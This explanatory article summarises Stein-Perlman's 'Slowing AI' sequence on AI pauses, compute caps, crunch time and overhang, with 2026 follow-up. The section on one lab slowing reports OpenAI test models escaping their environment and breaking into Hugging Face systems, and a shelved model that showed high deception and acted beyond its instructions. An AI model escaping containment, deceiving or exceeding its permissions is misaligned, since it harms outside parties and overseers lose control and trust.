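# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Slowing AI" sequence on ways to slow AI progress

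## What is the "Slowing AI" sequence, and which ways of slowing AI does it list?

*Slowing AI* is a set of nine posts, or "sequence", that Zach Stein-Perlman published in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated the risks of artificial intelligence. The posts are about which ways of slowing AI progress would lower the risk of a catastrophe and which would raise it. Stein-Perlman was then working on strategy and governance as a researcher at AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop. The group supported the project that the posts belong to.

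LessWrong's topic page *Slowing Down AI* applies the phrase "slowing AI" to voluntary commitments by companies, regulation and coordinated pauses, as long as the aim is to allow more time for safety research and rulemaking.

### The essay and the letter behind it

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, had opened the subject on 22 December 2022 with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It starts with the fear that someone will build a machine able to seize control of the world. One response is to build a safe machine of that kind first, and another is to keep anyone from building one, at least while nobody can tell how dangerous it would be. In Grace's experience, people in AI safety answered the second idea with "of course not" and stopped thinking about it.

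Grace did not claim to know that slowing AI would work, and she had no strong view on whether anyone should try it. But she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably", and that the whole range of options deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone dismissed it. Her firmest complaint was that people who work on technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) accept enormous difficulties as part of the job, while difficulties in slowing AI are treated as a reason to give up.

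At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. Stein-Perlman posted the letter to the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March, and published his first posts on slowing AI less than three weeks later.

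People wanted to slow AI for different reasons. *Navigating AI Risks* (2023), a newsletter for policymakers, lists avoiding a race to the bottom, giving society time to adapt to the effect on white-collar jobs, writing basic laws, and heading off disinformation and large-scale hacking. Stein-Perlman worried more narrowly that misaligned AI, meaning a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final). Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to prevent this, governments more time to respond, and everyone more time to find out whether the danger is real.

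Calls for slower AI progress have continued since that spring. In August 2026, Tom Davenport reported in *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* that 1,100 AI leaders and professionals had written a letter asking for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

### The vocabulary

A *leading lab* is a company at or near the frontier of AI capability. In September 2023 Stein-Perlman counted Google DeepMind, OpenAI and "maybe Anthropic". *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

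A *critical system* is an AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is unsafe. The definition in *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) also includes systems that could, if aligned, carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from other AI. Stein-Perlman grants that this is a simplification, because the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe differ somewhat from those needed to prevent one, and both depend on the state of the world as well as on the system. *Crunch time* is the period shortly before anyone deploys a critical system, when near-critical models already exist. The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or delay of making a given AI system safe. A lab cannot do that work on a system that does not exist yet, which is one reason he values extra time later more than extra time earlier.

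The remaining terms describe competition. *Lead time* is how far ahead, in time, one lab or country is of the next, and to *burn* it is to use it up by slowing down. If a lab is nine months ahead and halts for six while its rival carries on, it has burned six months of lead time and has three left. *Multipolarity*, in these posts, is the degree to which many labs are near the frontier with small gaps between them. (Other writers use the word for a world with several powerful AI systems.) A lab is *racing* when it goes faster because it has competitors. Stein-Perlman says more than once that racing is poorly understood.

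*Differential slowing* means slowing some labs, countries or kinds of AI more than others, and ordinary measures can do this. According to *Slowing AI: Crunch time* (2023), a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would hold back the leaders while others caught up, whereas restricting the spread of ideas would most slow the labs behind the frontier. More expensive compute would slow everyone by roughly the same amount.

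*Overhang* is the extent to which labs could quickly raise capabilities, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were free to. A *pause* is a halt to training runs above some size or capability, which labs may adopt voluntarily or a government may impose. The March letter called for a voluntary pause on training systems more capable than GPT-4.

### The nine posts and their author's opinion of them

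Stein-Perlman ordered the posts by priority and quality. He calls "Foundations", a long survey of about two dozen considerations, by far the best source on what matters in slowing AI, and recommends "How to think about slowing AI" as the short introduction. The catalogue of measures, *Slowing AI: Interventions* (2023), is at the low end of the order. He warns at the start that it is underdeveloped and "doesn't have the answers", and says he posted it mostly to prompt conversations. The two posts on "stopping dangerous AI" carry a similar disclaimer, and in both he tells readers they would do better to read other people's work.

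| Place | Post | Date | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading list | 17 April 2023 | important |
| 2 | Foundations | 17 April 2023 | important |
| 3 | How to think about slowing AI | 17 September 2023 | important |
| 4 | Cruxes for overhang | 14 September 2023 | good |
| 5 | Crunch time | 3 May 2023 | good |
| 6 | Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation | 10 September 2023 | good |
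| 7 | Interventions | 18 April 2023 | bad |
| 8 | Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal lab behavior | spring 2023 | bad |
| 9 | Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal US behavior | spring 2023 | bad |

So Stein-Perlman had the least trust in the posts that come closest to practical advice. He had read only about half the works on even the top-ranked reading list, and he wrote there that nobody was an expert on slowing AI.

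### The catalogue of measures

"Interventions" is a nested list with little argument. Stein-Perlman calls it poorly organized, does not endorse every entry, and notes that it is usually unclear who is supposed to act. He drew partly on Grace's essay and on Thomas Larsen and colleagues' 2022 list of ways to buy time.

Several entries concern evidence of danger, because a lab that does not know its model is dangerous has no reason to hold it back. These entries include safety research, presenting that research so that labs can follow it, and model evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things. An evaluation slows progress if a lab agrees beforehand to stop when a model fails, and then does stop. In April 2023, Stein-Perlman thought that developing such tests and getting the leading labs to agree to them was a promising plan, and he suggested working backwards from it to whatever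 would support it.

Evidence may not be enough when each lab is afraid of falling behind. In "Foundations", Stein-Perlman compares parts of AI development to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. One answer is shared safety standards. Another is partial transparency, through auditors or whistleblowers, which lets labs check on each other and so agree to slow down without having to trust each other. He also takes from Grace a proposal modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research. AI researchers would agree in advance on what to do in well-defined situations, up to dropping a line of research entirely.

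Stein-Perlman acknowledges a gap in this part of the list. It is not obvious why a lab would slow down if and only if doing so made others slow down too. Without a better account of racing, it is hard to know how much a coordination scheme would achieve.

Other entries would make the things labs need scarcer, starting with compute. A government that tracked chips and controlled access to them for large training runs could stop a lab from training its next, bigger model. A more unusual suggestion is to buy compute, since extra demand raises the short-term price and every lab's budget then pays for less training. Less investment in AI labs, or policy that made AI products less profitable, would also leave labs with less to spend. The list marks export controls as a "maybe", and both they and compute caps may backfire. It covers all of this in a few lines. *Technical Requirements for Halting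 Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) later set out technical measures that would let governments carry out a coordinated halt.

Data, ideas and people get the same treatment:

- **Data.** Privacy or intellectual-property law could keep companies from training on private data, which leaves their models less to learn from.
- **Published ideas.** Labs build on one another's results, so less publication means slower progress. Grace's example is a journal that checks a result and announces that it exists, but keeps the details back and records who was first. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues used an arrangement like this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.
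- **Talent.** Researchers could turn to less risky work, such as self-driving cars in place of large language models. Stein-Perlman also suggests avoiding whatever draws people into careers advancing risky AI, and he includes some AI safety training programs in that.
- **Research tools.** Obstacles to deploying AI tools for research would make it harder for labs to automate their own work.

Stein-Perlman observes in "Foundations" that the inputs to AI grow quickly, so small cuts to them delay progress only a little, and a substantial delay requires a sharper break in their growth. For example, if a lab's training compute rises tenfold every year, a rate he uses elsewhere in the post purely as an illustration, then halving that compute sets the lab back by log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.3 years, or less than four months.

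Policy can also act on the development and sale of AI directly. Rules that restricted large language models but not safer kinds of AI would push labs toward the safer kinds, and Stein-Perlman could think of no other way to get labs to prefer safer projects. Much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to be careful. Making it liable for harm done with its model would make a hasty release more expensive and waiting more attractive. He lists liability but wrote in a later post that he felt confused about it. The government levers he names, which he doesn't rank, include visa rules, antitrust law, expropriation and a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He adds that AI safety people overrate the need to persuade politicians, because technocrats could do much of this.

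Public pressure is the most diffuse of the mechanisms. Stein-Perlman quotes Grace's argument that if people broadly condemn AI progress, their disapproval will influence job choices, lab policies and national laws. Her suggestions include opinion pieces, television, science fiction and compelling demonstrations of risk. In the sequence's one test case, researchers had shown that an AI system for drug discovery could design toxic molecules. This had seemed beforehand like a strong candidate for a wake-up call, but as far as Stein-Perlman knew, nothing changed. He had other doubts about advocacy, mainly that it may convince people of AI's power more than of its danger.

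Stein-Perlman was "tentatively excited" about labs agreeing to slow down at the last minute, once frightening demonstrations and a clearer view of the situation had changed minds. He sounds keenest on this option, though it was not yet available. He deliberately left out some ideas because they seemed both unpromising and contrary to ordinary norms.

### What labs and the US government should do

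The last two posts are about actors rather than measures. In them, Stein-Perlman switches from "slowing" to "stopping" because strategists think about speed as a variable, while a company or government more naturally aims to stop something.

If he ran a leading lab, he would have it pause progress toward dangerous systems, persuade others to do the same, push for a pause enforced by governments, and be ready to pause again later. The lab should also publish less of the research that leads toward such systems, guard its secrets, deploy slowly, and limit outside access to its models where appropriate. It should commit in advance to slow down, or not to compete, when critical systems are near. He sees a first step in OpenAI's "stop-and-assist" clause, a promise in the company's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first.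 These recommendations are for people who run a lab, not outsiders with a little influence. He thinks someone with real control over an unsafe lab should perhaps make it safer, while someone with hardly any should perhaps try to slow it relative to other labs.

Stein-Perlman saw the US government's task as preventing the deployment of powerful AI until people know how to make it safe. The government could block development, block deployment, or make the world resilient enough that a bad deployment would do no great harm. He thought blocking development was the most promising. Ideally, auditors would test every large training run for whether the system would cause a catastrophe, and the government would shut down any run that failed. He conceded that good tests did not exist, and that the only known way to make an AI safe was to keep it too weak to cause a catastrophe.

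Without such a test, the cruder tool is a ceiling on training compute, backed by monitoring. His example is a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 that doubles every year, which would reach 8 × 10^26 in 2026. He also lists export controls, tracking of compute, better security at labs, incident reporting, and an antitrust exemption so that labs could legally agree to slow down. He mentions restricting publication too, though it seemed politically hopeless to him. Some object that China would carry on regardless, and he replies that Western labs and governments have ways to slow China even more than they slow themselves, such as publishing less.

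### Why "slowing AI" is a poor name for the goal

On the sequence's front page, Stein-Perlman says "slowing AI" is often a bad term for his goal. One problem is that "AI" is too broad, since he wants to slow only the kinds that could lead to catastrophe. In a footnote to *How to think about slowing AI*, he guesses that nearly all other AI is safe, including robotics, image generation, medical imaging, narrow game-playing, and routine data analysis. That leaves large language models, some work in biology and chemistry, and some reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

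The word "slowing" is also misleading because it doesn't specify when the delay comes or whom it affects. Stein-Perlman cared most about lengthening crunch time, and a measure that delays critical systems can still shorten that period if labs catch up quickly after it lapses. It can also hold back a careful lab and leave a careless one in the lead. He expected some ways of slowing AI to be great and others to be bad, and a list sorted by mechanism doesn't show which are which.

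## How does the sequence tell helpful slowing from harmful slowing?

Stein-Perlman judges a slowdown by asking what it changes besides the date when dangerous AI arrives. "Foundations" lists 22 of these variables, and he meant the list to be nearly exhaustive. He doesn't weight them, and they overlap. He thinks a tree or a graph might have suited them better. The post works best as a checklist. Someone with a proposal can use it to look for side effects, then change the proposal to avoid the bad ones.

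### The 22 variables

Six of the variables are about time. Stein-Perlman expects powerful AI sooner than he would like, so he considers delay good in itself, and even better shortly before powerful AI arrives. Extra time also helps safety research, governance work, the growth of the safety field, and labs that need to take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making AI systems aligned.

Eight of the considerations are about who leads AI development and how they behave. A measure might slow careful labs more than careless ones, or bring more labs to the frontier. It might change how easily labs coordinate, how well they are organized for dangerous work, how cautiously they deploy, who has influence over AI, where the West stands relative to China, and how wisely the eventual owners of powerful AI use it. A long delay also gives others time to replace the current leaders. Stein-Perlman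 thought the leaders of 2023 were better than a random draw from the possible leaders, so this would probably make things worse.

Three factors concern the technology: how quickly labs could scale up compute, how safe the chosen technical path is, and whether a measure slows the risky systems or all of them. Another three concern opinion: awareness of risk, the attitudes of governments and others, and whether labs and researchers like the AI safety community. Delay leaves more time for warning signs, which are events that make many people worry about AI accidents. But it could also reduce concern if people hear prophecies of doom for years and nothing happens.

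Slowing AI also has risks. While the world waits for powerful AI, people can misuse weaker AI, and the world stays exposed to dangers that powerful AI might have removed, chiefly other technologies and war between great powers. Slowing AI might also raise tension between those powers. By this reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the other dangers add in that year. Stein-Perlman doesn't estimate either amount. His later, shorter post sets the other threats aside in a footnote, so someone who fears war or engineered pandemics more than misalignment can't simply adopt its conclusions.

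### The four that matter most

"How to think about slowing AI" reduces the list to four variables:

1. the time until someone deploys a critical system;
2. the length of crunch time;
3. how safe the labs are that develop critical systems, which improves if labs become safer or if unsafe labs fall behind;
4. how inclined labs are to coordinate, or at least to avoid racing.

A slowdown can improve the first and damage the other three. Most of his unfavorable verdicts come from cases like that.

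Stein-Perlman values time shortly before critical systems are developed. Safety researchers, who in 2023 could only guess what a critical system would look like, would then have a near-critical model to study and stronger models to help them. Governments and labs would probably be more aware of the danger and more willing to act. A lab would also have the model it needs to align, so it could do the extra work of making that model safe (the "alignment tax").

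Stein-Perlman grants that by crunch time the field will be more crowded and the world may be changing much faster. "Foundations" adds that commercial incentives and momentum may make slowing harder just when it is most valuable. He concludes only that crunch time is "roughly" more valuable than the time before it, though it is unclear how much more, even for a single goal.

Grace's 2022 list of reasons people give against slowing AI included a version of this idea, which was to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Stein-Perlman turned it into an argument about when to slow AI.

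Commenters on the short post doubted its main premise. One said that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, was still working on models no bigger than GPT-2, so researchers had plenty to do without stronger ones. Another thought it outlandish to expect new systems to help with the harder parts of alignment, because people can't safely delegate to assistants whose competence and intentions are in doubt unless they already have the expertise themselves. If the commenters are right, the case for saving time until the end is much weaker and rests mainly on the alignment tax.

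### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, Lab A is nine months ahead of Lab B. Without a pause, A would have a near-critical model in month 21 and a critical one in month 24. A can pause for nine months either now or once it has the near-critical model.

| | No pause | Pause now | Pause at near-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a near-critical model | month 21 | month 30 | month 21 |
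| A has a critical system | month 24 | month 33 | month 33 |
| B has a critical system | month 33 | month 33 | month 33 |
| Crunch time before the first critical system | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

Both pauses delay the first critical system by nine months and use up A's whole lead, but only the later one adds nine months of crunch time.

The example assumes that A recognizes a near-critical model, that A then stops, and that nobody steals the model in the meantime. It also assumes that A doesn't speed up after the pause to compensate, and that B's pace doesn't depend on what A does. Stein-Perlman rejects the last assumption because labs share research deliberately, by publishing it and releasing models, and also leak it by accident, so progress at the frontier helps everyone behind it.

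Suppose leaks have cut A's lead to six months by month 21. A can then pause for only six months before B catches up, and crunch time lasts nine months instead of twelve. Leaks also make the early pause look better, because B has less to copy while A is paused and may arrive later than month 33. The later pause still gives more crunch time, but A's lead can shrink while A waits to use it.

### Multipolarity and racing

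Stein-Perlman wants to preserve lead time because it lets the leaders slow down later, makes it easier for them to coordinate, and may reduce racing. "Foundations" also offers a framing, the one he endorses least, in which the problem is the number of actors who could each end the world alone. A calculation with made-up figures shows why that number might matter. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% with three labs and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% with ten. Real labs copy each other's methods and mistakes, so the risks are not independent and the true increase would be smaller.

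It isn't obvious that a smaller gap between labs makes them race. A lab with a narrow lead might cut corners because it could lose first place within weeks, while one with a comfortable lead might relax. But if labs already train as fast as their chips, money and staff allow, a closer rival can't make them go faster. Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that it might help to have few leading labs, on good terms with each other and in one country or in allied ones. If they were all in one country, a single government could also regulate them.

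### The seven verdicts

The short post applies the four variables to seven scenarios. Stein-Perlman leaves aside which of them are realistic.

| Scenario | Verdict | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | great | Delays critical systems and lengthens crunch time, with negligible downside |
| One leading, safety-conscious lab slows now, alone | bad | Little delay; the lab becomes irrelevant and less safe labs build critical systems |
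| All leading labs slow together in crunch time | great | Adds time when it is worth most |
| All leading labs slow together now | bad | Some delay, but they burn lead time they will need later |
| Strong global treaty | great | Stops unsafe work everywhere, though a collapse could leave faster progress spread over more labs |
| Strong US regulation | good | Stops unsafe work within its reach, but labs outside may eventually take the lead |
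| US moratorium now | bad | If short, faster progress afterwards and more, less safe leaders; if long, labs abroad overtake |

The fourth verdict is consistent with "Crunch time", although Stein-Perlman writes there that buying time now largely does not trade off with buying time later. He is thinking there of things like policy, since a regime that slows dangerous AI today makes a similar one more likely tomorrow. He makes an exception for the leaders' own lead, which they can use up only once. If the leaders agree to halt together, they stop competing with each other, but the labs behind them close the gap. When everyone slows equally, as in the first scenario, the gap stays the same. An early slowdown should therefore be judged by whether it also slows the followers.

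"Bad" is still a strong word for the fourth case, because Stein-Perlman writes in the same post that coordination may make later coordination easier. That counts in favor of an early agreement, and he doesn't weigh it against the lost lead. One commenter objected that the scenarios describe only end states and leave out who negotiates and how, even though that process determines where everyone ends up. Stein-Perlman agreed that end states are not enough but thought them a necessary first step.

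At the time, Stein-Perlman gave even odds of human-level AI within nine years and expected DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep only a small lead over Meta, Inflection and others. Slowing down early could easily use up that lead, but preserving it would add little crunch time.

### Has crunch time begun?

Two of the verdicts depend on the difference between "now" and "crunch time", so applying them requires telling the two apart. A commenter asked whether anyone had criteria that the world had not yet met but very likely would meet before dangerous systems arrived. Without such criteria, he wrote, nobody could know whether crunch time had started. Another commenter thought it had started, "doubly so" since GPT-4, and asked which predictors had yet to be triggered.

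Stein-Perlman replied, without giving a list, that by crunch time he mostly meant a period shortly before critical systems when alignment research is much more productive, and that this period did not seem to have begun. In a footnote, he expected to predict crunch time decently well, perhaps a year ahead, by noticing near-dangerous capabilities, which is a usable but loose test.

Such capabilities were visible by late 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This falls short of what Stein-Perlman calls a critical system, but it is the kind of sign he said he would watch for.

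AI had also taken over much of the labs' own work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the effect and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speedup coming from AI. The estimate of the overall speedup is rough. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration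 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the finding very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as they now believe it has. Such a large change in three months is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about relying on the group's dates.

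If those dates are roughly right, crunch time by Stein-Perlman's test has already begun or will begin within months. That seems more likely than not on the evidence of late 2026. But nobody can confirm it until a critical system exists, and a lab that waits for confirmation will miss the period in which it planned to use its lead.

A lab could decide when to slow without anyone having to agree that crunch time has arrived. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a lab slows when it can't show that the next run is safe.

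### What happened when one lab slowed

A pause at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 partly tested the second verdict. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reports that monitoring, which is one part of the alignment tax, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

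OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs.

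Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Withholding a release does not stop training, and OpenAI kept the model and whatever it had learned from building it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that same month. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company gave up some sales and perhaps some prestige, but there is little sign that it lost much lead time. Withholding the model may even have slowed rivals slightly, since less information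 leaks from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Stein-Perlman's second verdict is that a careful lab that slows alone becomes irrelevant. He had in mind a lab that slows well before crunch time and falls behind for good, whereas OpenAI halted for only weeks and stayed relevant. The episode still supports the mechanism behind his verdict, because OpenAI lost something by slowing while its main rival carried on. OpenAI later made the same argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, reports their view that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and their proposal that labs adopt common thresholds. The proposal does not specify the first threshold.

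### Are the leaders still few and careful?

Lead time is only worth protecting if the leading labs would use it well. In 2023, Stein-Perlman thought these labs were "luckily safety-conscious" and luckily concentrated in America. The top two labs, which Axios names as OpenAI and Anthropic, are still American.

The first part is harder to judge. "Foundations" describes a safer lab as one more likely to slow near the end, accept the alignment tax and deploy cautiously, and OpenAI did some of each in 2026. All the frontier companies also signed a letter in favor of "pacing" development. But every major lab had reported recent cyber incidents, several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and both leading labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to keep releasing models. Good intentions also did not guarantee competence. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra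 model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened. Anthropic had accidentally given models under test unauthorized internet access.

The leading labs of 2026 are probably still more careful than an average replacement would be, which is enough to support Stein-Perlman's argument against slowing only them. But his favorite scenario also requires the leading labs to slow together during crunch time, and in August 2026 the top two could not agree on whether a pause was necessary.

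## Could a compute cap or national regulation backfire?

When labs can't agree to slow down, a government could make them. Critics expect that to backfire, because labs might leap ahead when a cap on training compute ends, or AI development might move to places where the rule doesn't apply.

### What people mean by "compute overhang"

The first objection is usually called "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang", but people use these terms for different things. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (March 2023), Stein-Perlman reported asking some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition useless because someone with good enough methods could train such an AI on very little hardware, so "enough hardware" means nothing unless one specifies the methods. He advised people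 to avoid the term or define it whenever they used it.

Stein-Perlman's candidate for a standard definition of overhang covered only how far labs could quickly scale up their largest training runs, which was narrower than the definition he later used in the sequence. He later suggested measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. An overhang of two orders of magnitude means labs could soon train with a hundred times as much compute as they use now.

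Commenters defined "overhang" differently. One said an overhang exists whenever someone might find the algorithm for human-level AI before labs have reached the largest training runs they could manage. Another, commenting on a later post, used the word for the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. He guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train but could run on about eight, so an escaped model would have plenty of machines to run on. A cap on training runs does not narrow that gap and may widen it.

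### The case that a cap makes things worse

Altman gave a short version of the objection in early 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest path was for human-level AI to arrive soon (short timelines) and then improve gradually (a slow takeoff), partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. One LessWrong reader took him to mean that chips would keep improving during a delay, so after ten years a small cluster might be enough.

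Altman was open to some limits. In the same essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. In early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of compute piling up.

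*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of the overhang argument. It shares Stein-Perlman's premise that time just before powerful AI arrives is worth more than earlier time, but concludes that it is worth giving up time now to get more later. A moratorium on large training runs would gain time now and lose it later, because it would add directly to the overhang. Stein-Perlman had considered this trade in "Foundations". He agreed that stronger models today would be welcome if they didn't change when powerful AI arrives, but he thought they generally bring that date forward.

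In a reply to Grace's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that by the time a misaligned AI finally arrived, better chips and more efficient algorithms would have made it easier for that AI to take over.

Belrose (2023) calculates in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that if the price-performance of GPUs keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, AI systems will be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause ends abruptly, labs can immediately put the whole improvement into training. Belrose doubts that a phase-out would fully fix this, because the hardware that labs could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause, and politics would probably make the phase-out hasty or haphazard.

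A sixteenfold jump, though, is less than two years of growth at the current rate, since Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs increase their training compute about fivefold a year. A ten-year pause that ended in a jump of that size would still delay AI by about eight years. The jump would be alarming only if labs also spent far more than before or had found much better algorithms during the pause.

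### When a cap causes a rebound

Stein-Perlman replied in *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, September 2023) that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if two conditions hold: the limit suddenly ends or labs evade it, and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. He considers it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI in general creates an overhang. If compute costs more or labs share fewer ideas, labs don't build up unused capacity that could later speed up progress.

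The second condition depends on how AI progress works, and Stein-Perlman offers two simplified models. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a paused lab returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to. In the resume model, the lab continues from where it stopped, at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays its progress by a year.

In his example, training compute grows tenfold a year by default, but a policy limits it to doubling each year. After three years, compute would be 10³ = 1,000 times its starting level by default and 2³ = 8 times under the policy. The rows below show what could happen if the policy then ends. The third row is an invented case between his two models.

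| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth in year 4 | Delay left at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10x | none |
| Cap ends, full catch-up | 8 | 10,000 | 1,250x | none |
| Cap ends, partial catch-up | 8 | 800 | 100x | 1.1 years |
| Cap ends, growth resumes | 8 | 80 | 10x | 2.1 years |

The delay in the last row is log₁₀(1,000 / 8) ≈ 2.1 years, and it is permanent. With full catch-up, there is no lasting delay, and labs go through three orders of magnitude in a year, probably including the ones where safety researchers most need time. But labs only return to the old curve, so dangerous AI arrives no earlier than it would have without the cap, unless the cap also led labs to better methods.

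Critics can't press the rebound objection at full strength while also objecting that a pause uses up the leaders' lead, because the two objections depend on different models. A leading lab that pauses loses ground for good only in the resume model, which has no rebound. In the catch-up model, which does have one, the lab soon regains its place.

Stein-Perlman thinks labs would only partly catch up after a compute cap ended, and says he doesn't know how far. He doubts they would catch up fully, partly because labs learn by doing. A lab would do better on a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue that pays for larger runs, attract investors and talented staff, and generate data from their users. A lab under a cap misses some of these benefits, so it lacks more than compute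 when the cap ends. Frightening capabilities can also turn people against building more, but he thinks that, on net, progress speeds further progress.

A compute cap could end suddenly in several ways. It could expire without renewal or end because some stated condition had been met. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success causes alarm. Stein-Perlman found a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. How easy a cap is to evade depends partly on its threshold, because monitoring every run above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20.

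He therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling to consider when it will end and what comes after. He prefers safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising ceiling, to a temporary one. A rising ceiling only partly solves the problem, because the ceiling in his own example rises and still builds up a 125-fold gap in three years. Such a ceiling helps only if it lasts, or if it rises fast enough near the end to close the gap in steps.

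Audits are better in this respect because each run must pass on its own merits, so there is no date when every lab is freed at once. But they require more judgment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime based on assessed risk that would reward companies for agreeing on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. The regime would be ideal if done well, but it is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective.

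Stein-Perlman's reply does not answer Shah's point, because chips and algorithms would improve even under a perfectly stable cap, and a misaligned AI that arrived in the tenth year could use all of those improvements. Belrose similarly argues that existing models get stronger during a pause, because cheaper hardware lets them try many ideas and check their own work. Anyone worried about these drawbacks of delay has to weigh them against whatever safety researchers do with the time.

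### Compute and training methods in 2026

In April 2023 Stein-Perlman estimated that the compute for a final training run cost about $40 million, a tiny sum for technology companies worth around $1 trillion. He expected spending to rise dramatically, which would leave labs less room for a sudden leap, and spending has since done so. The richest companies could have afforded a thousandfold increase then, to about $40 billion. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase on that would cost about $10 trillion.

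Large amounts of compute also take longer to get. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment, which would require new chip factories, takes four or five. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year, so the 1,250-fold jump in the example would add about three years and could not happen within one year.

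This protection fails if labs already have the chips. A cap on training runs wouldn't stop labs from buying chips to serve their customers, and they could use those chips for training on the day the cap ended. A government worried about a rebound would have to monitor the total stock of chips as well as the size of each run.

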